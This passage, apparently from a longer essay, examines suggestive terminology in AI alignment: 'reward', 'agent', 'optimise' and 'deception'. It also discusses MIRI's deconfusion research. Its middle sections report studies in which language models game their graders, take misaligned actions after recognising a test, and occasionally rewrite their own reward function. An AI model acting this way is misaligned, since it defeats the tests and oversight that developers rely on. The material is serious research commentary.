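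A positivist can therefore say, correctly, that hidden variables always passed the test, since the observations were possible in 1935, but nobody knew it then. Saying that *no* possible observation bears on a question is a claim about every consequence anyone might ever derive, and people are poor judges of that. In 1835 Auguste Comte, the founder of an earlier positivism, said we would never learn what the stars are made of. Within 25 years Gustav Kirchhoff had identified sodium in the Sun from the lines in its spectrum. It is reasonable to ask someone what they would expect to see if they were right. If they have no answer, that may be a good reason to work on something else for now, but it doesn't prove that the question is empty.

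The taboo procedure would have been a better guide than the test of meaning. Once Albert and Barry stop using the word "sound", they give the same account of everything that happened in the forest. But if Bohm and his critics had stopped using the words "hidden" and "real", they would still have disagreed. Bohm would have said each electron follows a definite path through the apparatus, and many of his critics would have denied it.

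## Disputed words in arguments about trained AI systems

In AI research, the disputed word is often a name that somebody gave to a piece of software. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the American AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) mocked colleagues who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves, or anyone else, that it carried out some part of understanding.

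Researchers could also name the loop after what it does. McDermott suggested NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER for a researcher who theorizes that understanding means finding where paths through a network of concepts meet. Readers can then ask whether finding intersections amounts to understanding, rather than assuming that it does because the loop is called UNDERSTAND.

The habit came from good programming practice. When people already know how to do a job, such as sorting a list, it helps to name a routine after its purpose. But someone writing an "understanding" program doesn't yet know how to do the job, so the name only describes what they hope the program will do. McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. According to the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted making the mistakes he ridiculed. One of his examples was Conniver, a programming language he had helped design.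 Its designers called its multiple databases CONTEXTS, which made it sound easy to understand a sentence in context.

Stored facts can mislead in the same way. A program that contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) seems to know something about happiness. McDermott changed the second term to G1073, and the statement looked much more dubious.

*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed these names among the fallacies in people's thinking about AI. A more general term is "suggestive name", a label implying that a program or process has abilities or motives nobody has shown it to have. Nobody writes the main loop of a neural network by hand, so suggestive names today mostly describe how developers train networks and what the training produces.

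### What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning, a network takes an action, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-scored actions more likely. While writing his PhD on the theory of this method, the alignment researcher Alex Turner believed that trained networks would themselves try to get as much reward as possible. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that the word "reward" makes this seem obvious when it isn't.

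His argument starts from what the number does. In the simplest version of the training he discusses, known as the policy-gradient method, each update is

θ_new = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward, and α sets the size of the steps. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

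Suppose a robot can either put a piece of rubbish in a bin or leave it, and keeps a score for each action. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of ½. The robot bins the rubbish and gets a reward of 1. With α = 1, the score for binning rises to 0.5 and the other falls to −0.5. The probability of binning depends on the difference between the scores, which is now 1:

1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

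A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have left it at ½. The reward only determines how far the parameters move. The robot doesn't receive it as an input, and the calculation would be the same for a robot that didn't know rewards exist.

Turner therefore proposes "cognition-updater" as a substitute for "reward". Suppose a person trains the robot by pressing a button whenever it bins something, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. If reward is thought of as something pleasant, it seems obvious that the robot will try to seize the button. If the button is called a cognition-updater, it is harder to see why a robot trained to find and lift rubbish would want someone to change its parameters. It might even avoid the button, since a robot that came to care about the button would stop collecting rubbish. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope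 added that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its aims, so the argument doesn't show that the robot is safe.

Many people argue that training selects for high reward and so should produce networks that seek it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and approaching red things as much as it favours seeking reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't settle which aim a network will acquire.

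Turner has since narrowed the argument. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, but later corrected this because it isn't always true. An update has to make the action more likely, but it could do so by strengthening some other computation. In 2023 he restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, holding that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program like AlphaZero, which searches ahead for the moves with the best expected result, aims at its score fairly literally.

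The 2022 essay also mentions two complications that later became important. First, if training covers many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, a habit of working out what earns reward could help with all of them, while training would strengthen each specialised skill only on its own task. Second, Turner hadn't analysed networks that learn from human writing before reinforcement learning, which is how developers make language models.

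### "Policy", "agent" and "optimise"

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a trained network an "agent" before they know how it works. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), Turner compares this to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". He prefers "policy", the standard word for a mapping from what a system observes to the probabilities of its possible outputs. A policy may plan towards a goal or merely react. He notes that researchers already used "agent" in 1995, so the name can't reflect any discovery about today's large networks.

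Some objections in the comments are practical. One reader noted that in AlphaZero the "policy network" is only one part of a program that also searches possible moves, so using nearly the same name for the whole program would be confusing. Another pointed out that several agents in one simulation can share a single policy. Turner's neutral substitute for "reward" is "reinforcement", which also fails when the number is negative, because psychologists use "negative reinforcement" for the removal of something unpleasant. He agreed that "reward" is hard to avoid in that case.

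One commenter made the more substantial objection that training on text corrects the network at every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score after a long series of actions. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves the network more freedom in how it earns that score, which may make it more likely to develop goals that apply widely. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning ties together abilities learned from text into the pursuit of goals. But he considers this an empirical claim with modest evidence, and thinks the word "agent" had made him too confident of it.

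"Optimise" causes a similar confusion. "Reinforcement learning optimises reward" can mean that the algorithm adjusts a network's parameters towards higher reward, or that the trained network looks for ways to get more reward. Turner recalls arguing about this with Yoshua Bengio after Bengio's talk on systems that maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have been describing the algorithm and Turner the network, which would make their dispute verbal. Turner replied that Bengio had been predicting how trained networks would behave in new situations. If Turner remembers the conversation correctly, the taboo procedure would not resolve the disagreement, because the two men expected different behaviour from the same network.

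### The replies to *Dreams of AI alignment*

Turner extends the complaint to much of the field's vocabulary in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), which quotes McDermott's advice at length. The terms he distrusts include "utility", "power-seeking", "attention mechanism" and even "training". He grants that some of them are useful, but thinks they distort people's reasoning and that everyone should replace them, at least in private thought. For instance, "optimal" could become "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". He also says that a large part of the argument for expecting disastrous AI accidents relies on "subtle word games".

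Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the names are misleading but said this is little evidence about whether the case for AI risk depends on them. He defended an argument by Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI trained in a fairly ordinary way eventually takes power because that would maximise its reward. Greenblatt wrote that the argument still stands if you replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner answered that he hadn't meant the essay to support his remark about risk, though he did believe the remark. He also thought that without the word "reward", Cotra would find it harder to justify singling out that goal from the others an AI might acquire.

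Greenblatt's substitution leaves the steps of the argument intact and makes it easier to see that one of them is a prediction about what networks learn, which no choice of words can settle. Turner's revised version of the essay, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, leaves out the remark about word games and adds "hallucination" and "reasoning" models to his list.

Another commenter wanted people to criticise arguments instead of vocabulary. The commenter uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, knows that no conscious mind has to anticipate anything, and didn't want to have to prove this in every conversation. The commenter thought critics could unpack a loaded term when it led someone to a false conclusion. Turner replied that this is roughly what he does. He decides that people are confused only after he has talked with them and found mistakes in their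 reasoning that match the faults in their words. But he counts loose wording as some evidence of loose thinking, and he worries about new researchers in particular. He estimates that these "word games" wasted about 3,000 hours of his life.

Waiting for the mistake takes effort. One reader described tracking two meanings of a word through an argument, the one the speaker probably intends and the one the reader would have meant, and objecting if the argument fails under either. This uses so much working memory that the reader can hardly do it when tired. Another commenter pointed out that long substitute phrases have the same drawback. Turner agreed that his phrase for "optimal" is impractical in conversation, but he thinks a long phrase soon becomes a single idea in private thought.

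An easier method, also from the comments, is to ask for a typical example. Someone who claims that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so turns every available resource into shoes. A critic can then ask why anyone should expect an AI to want things that way. For "optimise", another commenter proposed asking which feedback loop raises the quantity being optimised, when the loop operates, whether it always has the same effect, and what else it changes.

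Turner concluded that the community as a whole had failed to keep misleading connotations out of its work. One commenter agreed that only a handful of people understand the arguments for AI risk well enough to avoid being misled, but argued that a field's success depends far more on its best work than on its average work. Another had seen these confusions mostly among junior people. Turner was more critical of senior researchers, and thought some of them had invented the terms and still used them. A field's discoveries probably do depend mostly on its best work. But newcomers and officials often hear an average version of an argument, and Turner worried about Bengio's talk partly because Bengio influences AI policy.

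A more careful phrase can also make people think they understand more than they do. One of Turner's replacements for "optimal" refers to the beliefs that someone attributes to a system, and a commenter asked how we would know that a network has beliefs, or what a belief is. The commenter would rather keep "agency" as a name for something nobody understands yet than define it as "trained by reinforcement learning". Paradiddle made a similar objection to Critch's interviews about consciousness.

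In one of the more productive exchanges, a commenter considered it inevitable that people would eventually have AIs that are more or less "goal-directed optimizers". Turner barred the phrase and separated two claims it can cover. He accepted that people will have AIs that act on their own to achieve certain tasks, but denied that these AIs will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory assumes. The commenter replied that people will want to hand over their own planning to such a system and that competition may force them to, whether or not they are ready. They still disagreed, but now about what people will build and how it will work.

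### Whether trained models pursue reward

Part of Turner's question, restated without the word "reward", is whether a trained network will change its behaviour to suit whatever scores it. Researchers can test this, and in 2025 and 2026 they found that some networks do.

A system can behave well in training without having learned the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing system that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The paper's method is to give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards and compare how it behaves. A model that aims to please the grader should change its behaviour to match each belief, while one that acts out of habit should not.

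Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted by an average of 33% in the grader's favour. The shift was 86% in a version deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase this tendency, at least when the training rewards cheating.

Some models also discuss the grader in their written reasoning without special prompting. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports on two versions of OpenAI's o3 line saved during training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, they reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have acted to suit the grader without mentioning it. The paper also cites Anthropic research in which unwritten reasoning about graders increased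 over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the rewarded behaviour.

Researchers noticed models remarking more and more often that a task looked like a test of alignment, and called this "evaluation awareness". According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), they first supposed that the model was checking whether it was being tested or whether the scenario was real. But the model would often identify the test correctly, reason at length, and choose the misaligned action anyway. It seemed to be working out what the grader would reward, and the suggestive name may have slightly delayed researchers in noticing this. In a simple environment built to explore this behaviour, the model increasingly favoured hints about reward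 over direct instructions as training went on.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call reasoning of this kind metagaming, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a contributor reports that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The much higher rates come from unfinished models in tests meant to provoke it.

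It is harder to find out why a model attends to its grader. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want one to keep developers from changing it. OpenAI warns that metagaming may be hard to classify as one or the other. A contributor to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* adds that the written reasoning is often so long and roundabout that it fits many incompatible accounts of the model's "reason".

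Turner argued in December 2025 that cheating by language models doesn't refute his essay, because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is finding an unintended way to complete a task, as when a model writes the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. The other is optimizing for reward itself. A reward optimizer, as he defined it in 2022, would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. Researchers at Anthropic had tried to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

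But Turner conceded he had not considered that language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

A model that follows hints about reward over direct instructions comes closer to Turner's definition than one that hard-codes a few answers, but it might be treating the hints as the best available guide to what its developers want. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay for LessWrong, thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely but agrees with Turner that they don't follow by definition.

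### The alignment problem without "agent"

Hjalmar Wijk (2019), in *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*, tried to describe the whole problem without treating agency, goals or optimisation as basic. "Prosaic" refers to advanced AI built with roughly the methods that people already have. Wijk describes training as a search. Developers choose a large space of possible models, a prior probability for each, and a test. In his simplified version, they draw models at random until one passes. For any model that passes,

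P(model | it passes) = P(model) / (total prior probability of all models that pass)

The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model, so it matters what the model does in the rest. Wijk calls a failure benign if the model does something random or stupid that has little effect, and malign if the model acts competently but not as intended.

In his example, developers run simulations to find a robot that can clear rubbish dumps. They choose one that passes every test, but at a real dump it builds tiny self-replicating machines that eat the rubbish and then the rest of the Earth. The robot can only make these machines, so the disaster doesn't require general intelligence. A much milder real case is the version of GPT-4o that learned to write insecure code and then gave fluent, harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

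In these terms, the alignment problem is to prevent every malign failure while reducing the benign ones. These aims conflict. Developers help models cope with new situations by testing them more widely and favouring simple, general solutions, but this also makes the models more likely to be competent enough to cause a malign failure.

Wijk then asks whether the word "agent" is still useful. His answer depends on a hypothesis he calls H: if the prior strongly favours models with short descriptions and the test covers a sufficiently general set of situations, then a large share of the models that pass will work by predicting outcomes and choosing the actions that best serve some goal.

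An example with invented numbers shows why a model's length matters. A model of *n* bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. One model stores a separate response for every situation and needs 5 bits for each, while another plans and needs 300 bits in total. If the test covers 20 situations, the stored list takes 100 bits and is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the planner. If it covers 100, the list takes 500 bits and the planner is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the list.

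This explains why a wide test favours general models over long lists, but a general model need not be a planner with a goal. A compact set of rules of thumb might also pass the test, and H requires planners to do well against such rules too. Wijk calls the hypothesis hand-wavy and suspects it may be false, because real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about.

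Wijk nevertheless concludes that theories centred on agents and goals are probably justified. If H is true, these theories describe the models that developers are most likely to get. If H is false, developers might still find some combination of space, prior and test that yields such models, and could use only that combination. He even thinks it would be good if H were true, because people who knew a model's goal could predict its behaviour in new situations.

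Several readers found this surprising. One objected that an agent may have a reason to deceive its developers, while a model of another kind probably wouldn't. Another pointed out that finding the goal inside a neural network may be no easier than understanding the network. Wijk admitted to another critic that he had greatly oversimplified the task, but he still expected it to be easier than predicting a strange model whose workings nobody has words to describe. He also considered steering the search away from agent-like models, but the search might then find models that generalise just as broadly and are harder to recognise.

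### "Deception" and red things

In *Red-Thing-Ism*, Bostock (2025) imagines a botanist who goes to the Amazon to study "red things". She sees hummingbirds drink from red flowers and parrots eat red fruit, and guesses that red attracts birds. Then she finds leaves with red undersides. In the end, she can conclude only that certain pigments tend to make things red. Her category groups plant parts with different functions and separates red flowers from other flowers.

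Bostock thinks AI safety researchers often make this mistake, above all with "deception", which covers at least three things:

- An AI produces text that doesn't represent its best model of the world.
- An AI treats a person as someone with beliefs and tries to shift those beliefs away from what it thinks is true.
- An AI treats a person as a set of behaviours and acts to trigger one of them, much as someone might feed ants a mixture of sugar and borax.

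Producing false sentences, trying to mislead people and representing their beliefs often occur separately. A model that writes a liar's lines for a play produces false sentences without trying to mislead anyone. A model can also mislead the buyer of a used car by choosing true sentences that lead the buyer to overlook a fault. A program that learns which notifications make people open an app may not represent their beliefs.

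Bostock doesn't think separating the three is enough. A reminder to take one's medicine also triggers a behaviour, and hardly anyone would call it deception. According to Bostock, the boundary of "deception" is partly just "I don't like it", and the same is true of "misgeneralization". Nobody has yet translated this dislike into terms that describe how AI systems work, and doing so is a large part of the alignment problem. Researchers who try to detect deception or "scheming" (roughly, pretending to share the developers' aims while pursuing others) may therefore be relying on an answer they don't have.

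The charge is fair, but a category can depend on human interests and still be good for research. "Poison", one of Davis's examples, groups chemicals by what they do to human bodies, and toxicologists can measure what a dose does to a liver without a theory of what is good. A category based on dislike causes trouble when people can't say which measurable effect they dislike, as with many ways of influencing someone's opinion. The commenter Donald Hobson also defended categories that group organisms regardless of ancestry, such as "tree". Unrelated organisms that live in the same way can be alike in many respects, so such a category may be very useful.

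Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that "deception" may be unclear enough to taboo. He added that most researchers he knows who monitor models' written reasoning now try to avoid "faithfulness" for the same reason. But he thinks several other concepts are adequate for AIs of roughly human ability. One is "stealth", which a 2025 paper defines as a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. If a model hides a flaw in a program, people can compare what the reviewer believes with what the reviewer would have understood if the model hadn't interfered. This comparison doesn't require settling what is good or bad.

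Roger accepts that the comparison fails for an AI so powerful that it can make people believe anything about its actions. Such an AI would have to work very hard to give them even an approximately true picture, and the best approximation would depend on what matters to them. He thinks the word "scheming" makes sense within the same limits.

Bostock replied that a category can be useful for a narrow purpose, as plant colour is for arranging flowers, without giving later research something to build on. Bostock's concern was that work on roughly human-level AI might not carry over once its assumptions fail. Roger answered that the researchers he has in mind already explicitly exclude wildly superhuman systems, and asked for examples of assumptions they had left unstated. Roger's argument is stronger for systems whose work a competent reviewer could have understood without interference. How long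 that group includes the most capable models depends on how quickly their work becomes too difficult for reviewers to follow.

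## Deconfusion as a research programme in alignment

If Bostock is right that nobody can yet translate "deception" into terms that describe how AI systems work, someone needs to work out how. MIRI had already made this kind of work its central research aim. In *2018 Update*, written with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018) called it deconfusion, meaning making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

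Soares's example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out later and was no longer confused, though he was not nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor.

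Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members pair off with none left over. Adding the letters A to H to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't change the collection's size, because the letters can pair with 1 to 8, the number 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and so on. Subtraction fails because the answer depends on which numbers one removes. Removing all of them leaves nothing, removing those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so one can't prove that 8 equals 0 by subtracting infinity from both sides of "infinity plus 8 equals infinity".

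Deconfusion differs from dissolving a question in that it usually ends with a better concept, not just with no question left to answer. The question about infinity minus infinity did go away, but mathematicians kept infinity and later proved that some infinite collections are larger than others. They also didn't have to explain what makes the subtraction look legitimate to a ten-year-old, which Yudkowsky would require of a proper dissolution. The better concept matters more for alignment, because a developer who no longer feels puzzled by the word "goal" still needs to know what the system will do.

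### Why MIRI put concepts first

Soares starts from the habit of noticing confusion. If someone pressed him to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he writes, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense, which he takes as a sign that he is still confused. He doubts that such concepts are precise enough for handling very powerful systems. Developers could build those systems anyway, since evolution produced human brains without any model of the process. But few people aim to spread their genes, and Soares fears that developers who train a system towards one target will likewise get a system that pursues another.

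Deep Blue and AlphaGo wouldn't take over the world even with implausible amounts of computing power, partly because they reason about a board and not about the world. Soares finds it hard to say what reasoning about the world requires. It can't require correct physics, because ancient people reasoned about the world without it. He can't explain why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as a small model of reality when a chessboard doesn't. Anyone who wanted to keep a system safe by limiting what it reasons about would need to understand this difference.

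The argument's assumption that we can't safely do what we can't define is doubtful. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits the efficiency of a heat engine. In the meantime, engineers learned from boilers that burst. MIRI expects a failure with a smarter-than-human system to kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. MIRI's case for clarifying concepts first therefore depends on that prediction, and people who expect early failures to be survivable have less reason to accept the argument.

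### What MIRI counted as progress

Soares's list of past successes includes early statements of problems such as corrigibility, which is how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He also counts an argument that an AI with good aims would try to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he would judge it by his current aims. The mathematical results include a proof about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The proof shows that programs that can read each other's code can still cooperate in a single round, if each is written to cooperate once it proves that the other will.

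Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth, so it offers no guidance to someone who hasn't yet computed a distant digit of π. Garrabrant's team imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays a dollar once someone proves it. Each day an algorithm sets the prices, which are its probabilities for the statements. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for a long series of distant digits. If a tenth of them turned out to be 7s, a trader who bought every time would gain an average of 5 cents a share indefinitely. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, as long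 as no fast method predicts the digits. The traders do a similar job to the bookmaker de Finetti used to rule out incoherent beliefs about coins, but with limited computing power. The team proved that logical inductors exist, but the one they described is far too slow to use.

Soares says only that logical induction offers a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. Anna Salamon, then president of the Center for Applied Rationality and a MIRI board member, remarked that without the concept of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane. Soares also admits that outsiders had to judge the newer work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. MIRI therefore relied heavily on its researchers' own sense of being less confused, which the anagram experiments give some reason to distrust.

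Deciding what counts as nonsense is a related problem. Soares gives examples of confused remarks about AI from 1998. One is that an AI clever enough to kill us would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. That may well be false, but it is intelligible, and it needs refuting more than clarifying. By MIRI's own account, even its founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only afterwards that aligning it with human values would be difficult.

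### How to deconfuse a concept

The term soon spread beyond MIRI. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page applies it to any subject and lists about three dozen posts, including Turner's argument about reward. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, tried to describe how the work is done. He argued that people always deconfuse a concept for some application, even if it is only curiosity. He concluded that a researcher should look for a version of "goal" that helps with the problem at hand rather than for the essence of goals.

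Shimi compared deconfusion to writing a program one doesn't yet know how to write. Sometimes the programmer only needs to break the task into parts they understand. Sometimes the programming language lacks something the task requires, and the programmer has to build it first. Or they may notice that another field already has a suitable language. Shimi conceded that his account had not yet made anyone better at deconfusion, and so had not deconfused the concept itself.

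Shimi also described how the work goes wrong in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). A researcher with a mathematical background, tired of arguments that fail when colleagues question them, rushes to write down a formula, then studies the formula and forgets the idea it was supposed to capture. Shimi had done this himself with "goal-directedness", as Wentworth pointed out to him. He had even written a post arguing that he hardly needed to look at applications, but later decided that he was wrong.

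The other trap is to judge a definition as mathematicians judge a theorem, by its sophistication, elegance or generality. In Shimi's experience, good formal work in alignment mostly needs graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry, and an elegant model that leaves out something crucial is a worse model. He thinks philosophers and most social scientists tend to make the opposite mistake and should try simple models more often. A reply to the essay advises working through at least three uses of a concept, as different from each other as possible, before trying to unify them, and compares this to triangulating a point on a map.

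In 2022 Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, recommended a game in which a "builder" makes a proposal and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center had used this format to work on methods of getting an AI to report what it knows. To clarify a concept, the builder offers a definition, and the breaker looks for a case that it wrongly includes or excludes. The builder then repairs the definition or states an assumption that rules out the case. Demski thought of the two players as cooperating, and recognised that philosophers have long worked in much the same way.

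### A definition of optimisation

The discussion of Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system went very much like this game. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it. He doesn't look for a separate agent that does the optimising, so he treats a half-built house and its builders as one system.

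His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (*x*² − 2)². It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves *x* a little way down the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

x_new = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, this gives 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching 1.414. If someone changes the stored number to 1.8 while the program is running, the next value is 1.354 and the program continues towards the same answer. With this step size, it reaches that answer from any starting point between 0 and about 2.6. If it starts from 5, which is outside the basin, it jumps to −18, then to 1,141, and never comes back. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin dies.

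In an example from another researcher, Daniel Filan, a bottle cap counts as an optimiser if an optimiser is anything that makes the world score higher on some reasonable measure, because the cap keeps water in the bottle. Flint's definition avoids this result because the cap does nothing to get the water back if it spills, whereas a person who wanted a full bottle would refill it. The definition also classes a growing tree as an optimising system without classing it as an agent, which separates two ideas that people often confuse.

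Readers then looked for counterexamples to the definition. One asked about a metal bar heated at one end. The heat spreads until the whole bar has the same temperature. This happens from almost any starting pattern, and again if someone warms another spot. The bar fits the definition, but hardly anyone would say that it optimises. An exception for processes that merely increase entropy (roughly, disorder) would exclude the bar. But another reader pointed out that entropy also increases when a mushroom grows in a sealed container of soil and air, and a mushroom is surely as good an example of optimisation as a tree.

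Wentworth raised the opposite objection. A program can minimise a simple function by working out its derivative algebraically and solving for the point where it is zero. This is optimisation in the ordinary sense, but the program doesn't home in on anything, and if someone alters a number halfway through, the answer will probably be wrong.

A third objection is that how much a system optimises depends on which variables the observer includes. If a machine is given ten extra switches and resets them all to 0 at every step, the switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting arrangements and one final arrangement. The basin is then 1,024 times as large, but the target is the same size. By this measure the machine has become a far more powerful optimiser, although it does nothing new that anyone cares about. Abel and colleagues later argued the same about agency.

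*Defining optimization*, a page from a later wiki on agent foundations, still lists simple attractors like the metal bar among the difficult cases. It suggests that optimisation interests people because it is unusual or impressive, and a definition based on basins leaves that out. By Shimi's standard, the value of Flint's definition depends on the application. It helps in judging whether an AI system will return to a task after a developer blocks it, because it directs attention to which disturbances the system recovers from. It is much less useful for predicting which target a network will acquire in training, the part of "aiming" that worried Soares most.

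### From research to policy

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside its mathematical work. It hoped to find new foundations for optimisation that designers could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps that reduce its error. MIRI kept most of the details private.

Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares reported that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was flawed. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive.

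This verdict covered only the newer directions, not everything MIRI called deconfusion. The same update praises Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one divides up a situation, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

But MIRI lost hope in the older work too. By the start of 2024 it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research, and at the end of June its Agent Foundations team left to continue independently. MIRI (2024) called some of the team's work stellar, but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI says that technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022. It now writes that its efforts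 "failed to prevent the current emergency", and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. In early December 2026 the latest posts on MIRI's website were about policy and outreach, including a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance.

Running out of time is different from finding that clear concepts don't help. But outsiders can't examine most of the work that began in 2017, so they can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct. One reader of the 2024 announcement asked for a postmortem on the Agent Foundations work as well.

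### Paying off late, or never

Defenders of conceptual work say its benefits often come late. Soares points to Michael Faraday, whose intuitions guided him to discover a wide range of electromagnetic effects. Faraday could pass those intuitions on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, but James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations that other physicists could build on. After the Agent Foundations team left MIRI, one commenter argued that the team's kind of research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. Another asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development wouldn't fund the work people would need to do during the pause. Someone replying on MIRI's side said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad the team's work existed, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in that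 work to support it themselves.

Faraday is an example chosen with hindsight, and electricity was real. In 1867 Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms are knotted rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled all of space. Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots, partly to find out what kinds of atom there could be. He worked carefully and knew what he meant by a knot, but the ether doesn't exist, so he learned nothing about atoms from the classification. Mathematicians kept the theory of knots, and biologists later used it to study tangled DNA. Work on something that doesn't exist can still be worth doing, but a research programme with a deadline can't rely on its work finding another use.

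The comparable criticism of MIRI is that it refined the theory of ideal agents before anyone had shown that trained AI systems would resemble them. Turner's complaints about the field's vocabulary support this criticism, and Wijk thought the relevance of such theories depended partly on a hypothesis that he suspected was false. MIRI could have replied in 2018 that it wasn't trying to describe existing systems. It thought anything built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, and it hoped to supply better ones. But much of the work's value then depends on somebody building AI on those better principles, and Soares reported that the search for them had largely failed. It is unclear what anyone can learn about a language model from a theorem about logical inductors.

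Corrigibility has been easier to test. Researchers now check whether language models interfere with attempts to shut them down. They can do this without first deciding whether a model is an agent, because the concept refers to observable behaviour.

### Whether practice improves research

There is very little direct evidence that people who practise these techniques do better research. The Center for Applied Rationality came closest to collecting some in the mid-2010s, when it surveyed people before its workshops and again about a year later. On average, they rated their life satisfaction and effectiveness somewhat higher the second time.

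The follow-up had no comparison group. People often sign up for a workshop when they are dissatisfied, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Those who got nothing out of it may also have been less likely to answer the second survey. The workshops taught many things besides dissolving questions, such as planning and building habits, and participants made new friends there. Most importantly for alignment, people's ratings of their own effectiveness don't measure research quality.

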